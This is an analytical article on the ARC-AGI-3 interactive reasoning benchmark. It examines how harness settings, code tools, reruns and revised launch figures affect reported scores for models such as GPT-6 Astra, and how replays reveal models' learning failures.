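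OpenAI says it added the two settings one at a time. When the model's earlier reasoning was retained, it thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Adding compaction raised the score further and saved more tokens. But OpenAI published only the combined score, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 25 points came from each setting.

The two versions also differed in smaller ways. OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its newer interface, the Responses API, and set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. It says the two limits are nearly equivalent because almost all the text is game grids, in which each character is one token.

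OpenAI had an interest in the result, because it was testing its own model and published five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record. It reported one score for each condition, with no margin of error. But the gain of 25 points equals about six complete games out of 25, which is unlikely to be luck. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, because the games and both settings are public. Any earlier exposure to the public games should have helped the model in both conditions, so it would not easily explain the difference.

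François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted the method. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings that are available to every API user. He also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had repeatedly discussed how best to test the company's models, especially over compaction.

### ARC Prize's comparison of the two harnesses

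ARC Prize's September results are better evidence because ARC Prize does not sell the model and tested it on the hidden semi-private games. It ran Astra once at each of six reasoning-effort levels under each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
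| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Scores span 45 points under the Standard harness and about three under the Provider Adapter. One complete game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so all six Provider Adapter runs are within two games of each other, and there is no good reason to think Astra plays better at "high" than at "max". The headline 99.9% is the best of six single runs, which averaged 98.3%.

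The six Provider Adapter runs scored higher and also cost less, about $118,000 in total compared with $240,000 for the six Standard runs. ARC Prize also compared time and tokens across the public and semi-private games. In the 167 cases where Astra solved a game at the same effort level under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six levels, those cases are about a third of the possible 480, and probably the easier third. OpenAI's larger saving in July was for output tokens only, while ARC Prize's figure also includes the text the model reads.

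Astra needed less computation with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it did not have to keep repeating its own work. Extra computation therefore does not explain the higher score.

### The runs with no reasoning

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter. That is 34 points more than its best score under the Standard harness, a comparison that TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents as the clearest sign of how much the harness matters. (TNW is The Next Web, a technology news site.)

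Retained reasoning can't easily explain this result. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, there is none for the harness to retain, and the 61.5-point gain at that level must come from something else. Compaction is the obvious candidate. If so, losing old frames and replies hurt Astra at least as much as losing its private reasoning did. Alternatively, some hidden reasoning may continue at "none" and be preserved by the Provider Adapter. The interface may also matter in some way that neither organisation has described. Running Astra with each setting switched on separately would help decide between these explanations, but ARC Prize has not published such a test.

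It is also odd that "none" beat "low" by 17.7 points under the Standard harness. Astra may be doing its thinking in the visible reply at "none". If so, its replies should be longer at "none" than at "low" and show more of the working. Someone with the recordings could check this, because the benchmarking software saves the model's full replies on the tester's computer.

Chance could also explain the difference, which equals about ten complete games. A difference that large would be surprising if each game were a long series of independent questions. But a model that gets stuck on an early level loses nearly the whole game, so a few unlucky openings can have a large effect. Two or three repeats at each level would show whether chance explains the difference, at a cost of roughly $40,000 to $50,000 a run.

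### Does one harness inflate the score, or the other understate it?

Some commentators concluded that the Provider Adapter inflates Astra's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, and reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". The serious argument for this view is that software designed by OpenAI does part of the work of deciding what is worth remembering, which the model has to do itself under the Standard harness. Some of the credit therefore belongs to OpenAI's engineers. Other companies' software may be better or worse at this, so differences in scores may partly reflect differences in software.

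The complaint about access is mostly wrong. TNW, although critical of OpenAI's claims, points out that the harness uses documented features that any developer can call. A rival can't run its own model through OpenAI's service, but ARC Prize defines the Provider Adapter condition as the use of whatever context-management features a provider has designed. As for prompts, OpenAI and ARC Prize both say the change is to memory, and OpenAI says the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Neither setting contains a rule, map or strategy for any game, and everything Astra remembered under the Provider Adapter came from playing. Harnesses that let a model write and run code, however, add a new ability.

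GPT-5.6 Sol's result is also evidence against the inflation argument. OpenAI gave that model the same two settings in July, and it scored 38.3% on the public games. If the harness were responsible for most of Astra's 99.9%, the older model should have scored much closer to that. TNW's headline is therefore wrong to credit the harness and not the model, since a nearly perfect score required both.

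OpenAI doesn't say what writes the summary during compaction, only that "we summarize it and continue". If Astra writes it, Astra is still choosing what to remember, much as it does when it takes notes. But if another model or program writes it, the 99.9% is partly due to that other system.

OpenAI thinks the Standard harness understates the model's ability. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning as part of the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex use them the same way. Removing the reasoning after every move puts the model in a condition that it did not meet in training and that most customers never use. ARC Prize's own policy gives this view some support. The policy is to give people and models the same test, so that nobody benefits from extra information or context, and people playing the games do not forget their thoughts after every move.

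ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage under the Standard conditions. That is reasonable, but it means the games also test how well a model handles an unusual form of forgetting.

The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies, because they all use the same interface. The Provider Adapter score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, because its failures are less likely to be due to forgetting.

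### The mistaken comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran with a harness that "changes two settings". The other two scores come from the Standard harness, so the table compares one model that had its full memory with two that did not.

The 92.1-point difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol has two parts. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, a gap of 54.9 points. The remaining 37.2 points are the difference between Astra's own two headline scores and are mainly due to the harness. Only the 54.9-point gap is a comparison under similar conditions, because both models played the semi-private games through the minimal interface, though their budgets may have differed.

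TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Other writers avoided this mistake on the same day. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the Standard score first, and *GPT-6 Astra*, by the independent developer Willison (2026), gave both scores with their costs.

The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%. Those scores came from different games as well as different harnesses, since OpenAI used the public set and ARC Prize used the semi-private one.

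| Scores compared | Games | Harness | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 62.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | Same | Same | Progress between the models |
| Astra 99.9%, Astra 62.7% | Same | Different | Mainly the effect of the harness |
| Astra 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | Same | Different | Both effects, mixed together |
| GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, Opus 5 30.2% | Different | Different | Very little |

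ARC Prize's September results did not include a run of GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, which would be the ideal comparison. The closest substitute is OpenAI's 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9%, which suggests a lead of about 62 points when both models can remember, close to the 55 points under the Standard harness. The two scores come from different sets of games, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests that Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol under either condition, and that readers who saw only the mistaken comparison were right that Astra leads but wrong about the size of the lead.

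### The changes to OpenAI's launch figures

OpenAI also changed several numbers in its launch announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for Fortune by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI had put the announcement online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrawn it, and published it again later that afternoon. It told Fortune that it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the announcement, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

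| Figure | First version | Changed to | By 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software flaws (ExploitBench) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
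| Claude Fable 5.1, health questions (HealthBench) | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, health questions (HealthBench) | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, programming | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

A higher score is better on every measure in the table except hallucination rate, where lower is better. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The table doesn't really support TNW's view that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. The mathematics changes made Astra look better by lowering its rivals' scores, but the change on software flaws helped the older model and the health changes helped Anthropic. OpenAI had also reversed most of the changes by 5 September. The only changes in the table that remained were the better health scores for Anthropic's two models and a 0.2-point gain for Astra in programming.

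Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.99%. By 5 September the page gave 99.9%, and ARC Prize lists the score as 99.95%. The figures in the draft and the later page match two rows of ARC Prize's table, 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI may therefore have replaced the "max" score with the "high" one, since it says it reports the highest score at any effort level.

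OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, were more suspicious. They said that a company can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is good for marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the technical document released with Astra had hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the corrections, because the model version, the harness and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revise a score.

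On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness affects the score much more than the choice to report the best run. Reporting the highest of the six Provider Adapter scores instead of their average raised Astra's result by 1.6 points, while using the Provider Adapter instead of the Standard harness raised it by at least 36 points.

### What a comparable score has to state

Chollet acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he found it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize's policy now partly meets this condition. The policy commits ARC Prize to labelling the harness for every ARC-AGI-3 result, calculating costs from retail prices, declaring any tools, and explaining why it has left out an effort level.

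ARC Prize does not always follow the policy. It lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in one unlabelled column of its results, which encourages the comparison that TNW had to correct. ARC Prize says in its leaderboard notes that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but each of Astra's 12 runs cost more. It also says there that it counts any task a model did not complete as a failure, so technical faults as well as bad play can lower a score.

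A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know the following about each:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and whether the score is the best of several
- the set of games, their version, and the scoring rules in force at the time
- what the harness keeps between turns, how much text it can hold, and how it shortens a history that is too long
- any tools, and any instructions beyond the standard prompt
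- the number of runs, the cost, any spending limit, and the treatment of unfinished games
- who ran the test, and what has changed since an earlier published figure

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with its reasoning retained and long histories compacted. In a single run at "high" reasoning effort, the best of six effort levels, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. At the same effort level under the Standard harness, which keeps only visible notes, it scored 54.8% for $40,705.

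## Systems that add code tools, search or written strategies

The Provider Adapter harness changed only what Astra could remember. Many developers have gone further and built systems that do part of the exploring for the model, or tell it how to play. They have added four kinds of help, and most systems combine several:

- search, in which a program tries actions and records what they do
- code tools, with which the model writes and runs its own programs between moves
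- subagents, which are separate instances of a model that each work on part of the problem and report their findings
- written instructions from someone who already knows the games or their format

Several of these systems score close to 100% on the 25 public games. What such a score shows about the model depends on the kind of help it had.

### Search that needs little understanding

StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's competition on its 2025 preview games. It used an image-processing network that learned during play which actions were likely to change the frame, and it tried those more often. In the game vc33, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen respond.

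StochasticGoose finished 18 levels and scored 12.58% under an early version of the scoring. It used 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per finished level. Under the limit that ARC Prize now applies to models, it would have fewer than 25 actions on the first level of vc33 and would run out long before it learned what to click.

The graph search by Rudakov and colleagues, which maps visited states and heads for the nearest untried action, came third by number of levels. It sorts the blocks of colour on the screen into five groups by how much they look like buttons, and clicks on the most button-like group first. It also ignores anything that looks like a status bar, because the bar changes with every move and would make each resulting state seem new.

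A search program can complete more levels than a language model agent but use its actions less efficiently. Rudakov and colleagues compared their graph search program with random play and with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write code. With about 4,000 actions per game on the three hidden preview games, random play finished six levels and the GPT-4.1 agent finished five. But the GPT-4.1 agent scored 8.04% in the competition with about 12,000 actions, while the graph search finished 12 levels and scored 3.64% with about 278,000.

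### Code tools and a complete log

A group at Duke University built one of the simplest systems with code tools, and *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. After every action, the harness records the level, the model's plan, the action and the resulting board in a text file, which it never shortens. The model can search the file with ordinary commands or write a program to analyse it, for instance to find every action that raised the score.

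In one game, Claude Fable 5 used the log to test its understanding without using up any actions. It wrote a small simulator, ran its past moves through it, and compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones. Where they differed, it revised its rule.

Fox and colleagues also ran the same coding agent without the log. Adding the log raised the score on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. The full system averaged 42.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, so the agent without the log must have scored between about 21% and 27%. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.5% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's minimal interface. Those games and limits were different, but an ordinary coding agent probably accounts for a good part of the improvement over 0.5%.

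### The Duke harness on games its designers had not seen

ARC Prize tested an early version of the Duke harness before the benchmark's launch and uses the result as its main evidence against specialised harnesses. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On the game bp35, it scored 0.0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of specially engineered harnesses on games their designers have seen does not carry over to games new to the designers.

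These two examples don't support that conclusion very well, because the designers had seen neither game. The 97.1% is therefore a striking success on an unfamiliar game. Together, the two results show only that the harness transferred unreliably, not that it failed to transfer. Comparing the average score on the three games the designers had seen with the average on the other 22 would give much better evidence.

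The game bp35 is also harder than tr87. Two of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished it, compared with six of the 12 who tried tr87. The harness may have failed on bp35 because the game is hard rather than because it was unlike the games the designers knew. Still, anyone who saw only the tr87 result would have badly overestimated what the harness could do.

### Subagents that share their findings

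Arcgentica, built by the company Symbolica, divides the work among several instances of a model. A main agent delegates to four subagents, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. They record hypotheses and findings in a shared database, so one can use another's conclusion without reviewing every frame behind it.

Symbolica announced a score of 36% with Opus 4.6 on the day the benchmark launched, under the title *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. The 0% was the official score on hidden games, while the 36% came from the public ones. Fox and colleagues recalculated Symbolica's result as 39.0% under the current scoring rules, about three points below the score of their own single agent with the same model. This is some evidence that a team of subagents isn't necessary, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

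### Strategies written in advance

Instructions vary in how specific they are. ARC Prize's replay program is at the most specific extreme. It scores 100% on the public games by repeating recorded human moves, but it learns nothing and would be useless on a new game.

In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, an open-source project, an agent plays a game, writes a manual of what it found, and can use the manual when it plays the game again. Bedi (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% without manuals and 100% on later runs with them. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after receiving GPT-5.6's manuals. This shows that GPT-5.6 can write a good manual and that Gemini can follow one, but the manuals left Gemini much less to discover for itself.

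Most developers give the model a method instead of a solution. Sergey Rodionov's first system used a prompt of around 600 lines, with instructions to write a simulator of the game in Python and keep improving it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions, all of which could run Python, to find out which parts of the method helped.

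1. The model describes in words how the game works.
2. It must also maintain a simulator.
3. It also receives regular prompts to simplify the simulator.
4. It must also check that the simulator reproduces every recorded frame exactly.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The fourth version always came first, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring a simulator did not always help, since the first version beat the second in both tests with GPT-5.5. A better model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version.

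With GPT-5.6 Sol, the fourth version completed every public level and scored about 99%. At the highest effort, the first version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This suggests that people need to write less of the strategy as models improve. Rodionov claims only that the system has mastered the public games, because GPT-5.6 Sol was released after those games and he did not test the system on hidden games.

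### Near-perfect scores on the public games

The best-known scores come from Schema, Strands Agents and NVIDIA's Agentic Variation Operators (AVO). All are for the 25 public games, and ARC Prize has not verified any of them on hidden games.

| System and model | Score | Tools | Who checked it | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Twelve custom tools, including a test for the simulator | Its developers; Fox and colleagues rescored released runs | Games that scored below 80% |
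| Schema, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | A similar simulator-based method | Its developers | Games that scored below 80% |
| Strands Agents, with Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | Shell commands, text search and files | Its developers | None mentioned |
| AVO, with Claude Opus 5 | 100.00% | A coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor | NVIDIA, using ARC Prize's official scorecard | None mentioned |

Schema has the model write a function that predicts the next board from the current board and an action. The model tests the function against its recorded moves, then uses it to search for a winning sequence of actions. The announcement, which westurner quoted on the forum Hacker News, rounds the higher score to 99%.

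The Strands Agents result comes from the vendor's own promotional page, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which attributes the score to "the same minimal harness" that developers use in ordinary products. But the code on the page also includes parts made for the benchmark, such as a file in which the model must list its next actions, and takes its log and tools from PRO-LONG. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, so the model itself made many of the decisions about how to use those tools.

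NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. AVO keeps a record of its earlier work, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions. The official scorecard is good evidence that those actions earned AVO its score, but it doesn't show how the system chose them.

Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's own test, and takes the difference as a sign of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness". The comparison mixes public games with semi-private ones. TNW made the same mistake when it reported that NVIDIA's harness had taken Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. NVIDIA warned in the body of its announcement that the two numbers do not measure AVO's contribution, although its subtitle suggests that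 they do.

A different NVIDIA system allows a fairer comparison. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, up from 13.3% for the same model in ARC Prize's harness. Code tools account for only part of this 72-point gain. OpenAI later raised the model's score to 38.3% by improving its memory alone, which leaves about 47 points for everything else.

### How reruns raise a score

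Suppose a system has an even chance of solving any game it tries. If it plays each game once, it will solve about half of them. If the developers repeat each failed game once and count the better result, the success rate rises to 75%, because the system fails only when both attempts fail:

$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.75$$

If a system has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and its developers count only the best of three attempts, its expected success rate rises to 87.5%, even though the system is no better at learning. If the developers averaged all the attempts, the expected rate would stay at 50%, and extra runs would only make the estimate more precise.

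Reruns especially affect how reliable a good system looks. A system that solves 90% of games on a single attempt would solve 99% if the better of two attempts counted. On the public games, it would then probably fail none instead of two or three.

Schema's developers reran every game that scored below 80%, switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 or giving GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. Comparing this two-attempt score with ARC Prize's single runs is unfair, though using the expensive model only on games that need it may be a sensible way to save money. The simple formula can't recover Schema's single-run score, because the second attempt used a stronger setup and both attempts may fail on the same hard game.

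Fox and colleagues found large differences between runs for most models and label the average and the best result separately. Their highest score, 97.4% with Fable 5, is the best of two runs.

Keeping notes from an earlier run also raises a system's score because the system already knows some of the rules and can skip part of the exploration that the test is supposed to measure. Performance with such notes can be worth testing in its own right. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run, Fox and colleagues let an agent keep its log for five attempts. Its best attempt reached 40.8% on a measure of progress, compared with 25.7% for the best single run without earlier attempts to draw on. But ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people who have never seen the game, so a score from a rerun with notes does not measure the same ability.

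### The official and community leaderboards

ARC Prize tests general-purpose models on the semi-private games for its official leaderboard. By default, the models get no code tools. Developers of other systems can submit to a community leaderboard, where they report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games. ARC Prize gives these entries a light review but does not normally check the scores.

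ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that high public scores had become common by the summer of 2026. Reported scores included 100.0% for a system called Tycho at a cost of $2,986, 99.9% for Retrodict at $654 and 99.0% for Rodionov's system at $400. As of 25 November, the leaderboard did not include Schema, Strands Agents, AVO or Arcgentica.

Some other systems on the list scored much lower. OpenClaw, an existing agent harness that ARC Prize adapted to play the games with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% in May. A weaker model may partly explain the low score, but the result still shows that code tools do not guarantee good performance.

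Community entries are supposed to be "general purpose and reproducible". Yet ARC Prize's own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", is described as having the maximum human intelligence built into a harness. It scored 95.3%. It looks like a joke meant to criticize the other entries, and it may be a version of the replay program.

### Whether help from a harness should count

ARC Prize holds that a general system should not need task-specific help. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, not "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a harness. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats any result with code tools, including its own test of Astra in PRO-LONG, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

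Forum users argued over Symbolica's harness in the discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. One user wrote that it was an interesting experiment in harness design to give an agent a simple, efficient way to play without telling it any solutions. A critic replied that the benchmark is not about harness development, and that a sufficiently complex harness can solve its tasks rather easily. Both points can be true, because a harness that contains no solutions can still include a lot of advice about how this sort of game works.

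Others object to excluding harnesses at all. They argue that people also rely on memory and tools, and that using a notebook doesn't make a scientist less intelligent. momom2 compares the exclusion to forbidding models to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's own account of that history somewhat supports the objection. ARC Prize says step-by-step reasoning began as an outside addition to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model, and it expects the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of models too.

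Deployed products are also whole systems, and someone choosing one for a long task has little reason to care which part makes it succeed. For that choice, the complete system's score is the right one to use, as long as the developers did not know the test tasks in advance.

A claim that a model is a general learner needs to separate what the model contributed from what the added help contributed. The important factor is how much knowledge of the games the help contains. A Python interpreter is useful for almost any task and contains none, a 600-line prompt on modelling the games contains some, and a recording of the winning moves contains the full solution. ARC Prize's rule against code tools is therefore stricter than its own argument requires, though it makes models much easier to compare. Astra's score of 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, without code tools, also shows that the strongest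 models no longer need them for these games.

### A test with a frozen harness

Developers could test whether the learning comes from the model or the harness by running the same model with and without the harness on tasks they had never seen. They would fix the harness's prompts, tools, memory rules and number of attempts before the test. For a new kind of task, someone outside the team could write the small program that connects the task to the system. This program should only translate observations and actions.

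| Where the frozen harness improves results | Most likely source of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Only on games its designers had seen | Their knowledge of those games |
| On hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but not on other tasks | Their knowledge of the format |
| On hidden games and unrelated tasks | Tools and methods of general use |

Running several models in the same harness would show how much the model contributes. If a weak model gained almost as much as a strong one, the harness would account for most of the improvement.

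Some systems have worked in more than one domain. PRO-LONG's log improved results in NetHack by up to 2.2 times. Models probably know that game's rules from training, however, so the result is better evidence that the log helps them use a long history than that it helps them discover rules. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that played Pokémon before ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 20.5% on the public games. NVIDIA says it used the same underlying agent for GPU kernels and ARC-AGI-3. But it built a new interface for the games, using ideas from VISTA, another system that had played them, so this did not test a frozen harness.

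Testing on hidden games should be affordable. ARC Prize may select exceptional open-source entries for verification on the semi-private set, with a spending limit of $10,000. Rodionov's 99.0% run cost about $16 per game, so running all 55 semi-private games at that rate would cost about $880. Running the same model without the harness would provide a baseline for comparison.

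## What replays and notes show about learning

A model can win a level because it has worked out the rules or because it happened to press the right keys. A replay, which records a game move by move, can help tell the two apart. ARC Prize publishes replays with its ARC-AGI-3 results, so outsiders can compare a model's moves with the notes it wrote while playing. If the harness gave the model code tools, they can also read the programs it wrote.

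The best sign of understanding is a correct prediction made before the move. A note written after a win is much weaker evidence, because almost any theory can be made to fit a known result. The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* submits a prediction with each batch of actions, so every batch also tests its understanding of the game. Partway through a stored plan of 42 actions in the game m0r0, the agent ran twenty frames from the game through its own program to check that the plan still held. It finished all six levels with close to the maximum score. A long plan that passes a check halfway through is evidence of understanding because random search would not produce one, even if it might win a level.

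### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default test, so its traces come from a separate "analysis mode" run that prompted it to explain its reasoning more fully. These traces may differ from its reasoning in the officially scored run.

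The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the game about matching a key to an exit, for the brick-breaking game Breakout. It based a theory of the whole game on a visual resemblance and wasted actions testing that theory.

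The third error was to win a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus won level 1 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. This belief was false, but level 1 could be won despite it. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent won the first level of wa30 with a theory of "pushable boxes" and then failed the second by relying on it. At each new level, a player has to decide which of its beliefs apply to the whole game rather than only to the previous level.

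In ar25, Opus had a better theory. It identified the mirrored movement at step 4 and won level 1. On level 2, it found at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began making up rules about punching holes.

The scores rank these two first-level wins in the wrong order. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, where its theory was wrong, and 0.15% on ar25, where its theory was right. The public games have six to ten levels, so if Opus finished only the first level of each, it earned at least 43% of the available points on level 1 of ka59 and at most about 8% on level 1 of ar25.

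ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. On ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept going back to theories based on Tetris, Pong and other games.

This describes the models' behavior well but doesn't establish its cause. OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to a harness that discarded its plans after every move, and the same loss could explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had nearly answered. It is a less convincing explanation for Opus on ka59, where the model kept a theory it should have dropped.

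GPT-5.5's performance on the game cd82 depended on the setup. In ARC Prize's analysis, it misread cd82 as a game about sand or flooding an area with colour. But when Fox and colleagues gave it code tools and a longer memory, it finished the game consistently. Its successful runs took a median of 271 actions without PRO-LONG's complete log and 213 with it. A failure in a replay may therefore reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability to learn.

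### Decoding one of Astra's notes

Astra's notes are much more compact. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that turn a hub and change the lengths of coloured parts. Astra's notes at frame 219 included "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", where 8 and 14 stand for colours.

| Part of the note | Meaning |
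|---|---|
| L8 | The game is on level 8 |
| hub q2 | The hub is in rotation position 2 |
| (8↓) | Probably, the part with colour 8 points down |
| 14=1 | The part with colour 14 has length 1 |

The notes for the same frame also contained a plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This means making the colour-8 part three units long, pulling the colour-10 part back to two, and then shortening the colour-8 part to one. Lengthening a part only to shorten it again makes little sense unless something useful happens in between, so the plan suggests that Astra had a theory about how the parts affect one another, as well as a list of what each control does.

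Astra also kept such a list, in which the entry "14+=(59,11)" at frame 235 gives the cell to click to lengthen the colour-14 part. Together, these notes record the state of the game, the next steps and how to do them, in far less space than a frame of 4,096 cells. A reader can check them against the replay by seeing whether Astra's next clicks follow the plan and whether the parts then move as it expected.

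### Programs for a maze game

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness with the searchable log. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It then added rules for fighting in `combat_solver.py` and a model of the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what happened in the game.

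In these files, Astra extends its account of the game to cover more of the mechanics. GPT-5.5 did something similar in m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. PRO-LONG's instructions don't include building a world model, but GPT-5.5 wrote functions to predict the blocks' movements and expanded them for later levels, for instance by adding a variable for switches. It then searched for routes of more than 50 actions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

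Fox and colleagues also measured how much each tool contributed to GPT-5.5's score on the public games. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the model write and edit files raised it to 41.2%. Most of the gain came from Python, which let the model analyse the log with code.

Saved notes mattered surprisingly little when the model also had a log. After each call, Fox and colleagues deleted everything GPT-5.5 had saved in its workspace except the log, and the score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the log, the same deletion lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%. A model with a complete log can evidently play well without good notes, so poor notes are weak evidence that it has failed to learn.

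### Why models tend to grasp a game or fail

ARC Prize observed "a more binary-like pattern" in frontier models than in brute-force programs. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, but otherwise it tends to fail.

This suggests that the models learn by finding a rule and reasoning from it. StochasticGoose instead learned over thousands of actions which clicks had an effect. If a person needs 30 actions for a level, a model that finds the rule after 12 can plan its remaining moves without using any actions, and might finish in another 15, for a total of 27. If the model never finds the rule, planning won't help, and ARC Prize stops it after 150 actions.

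Repeated runs partly support this explanation. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in PRO-LONG, but scored 60.1% when counting the best of five runs. If a game depends on one idea, a model might think of it early in one run and miss it in the next, which would produce a gap this large.

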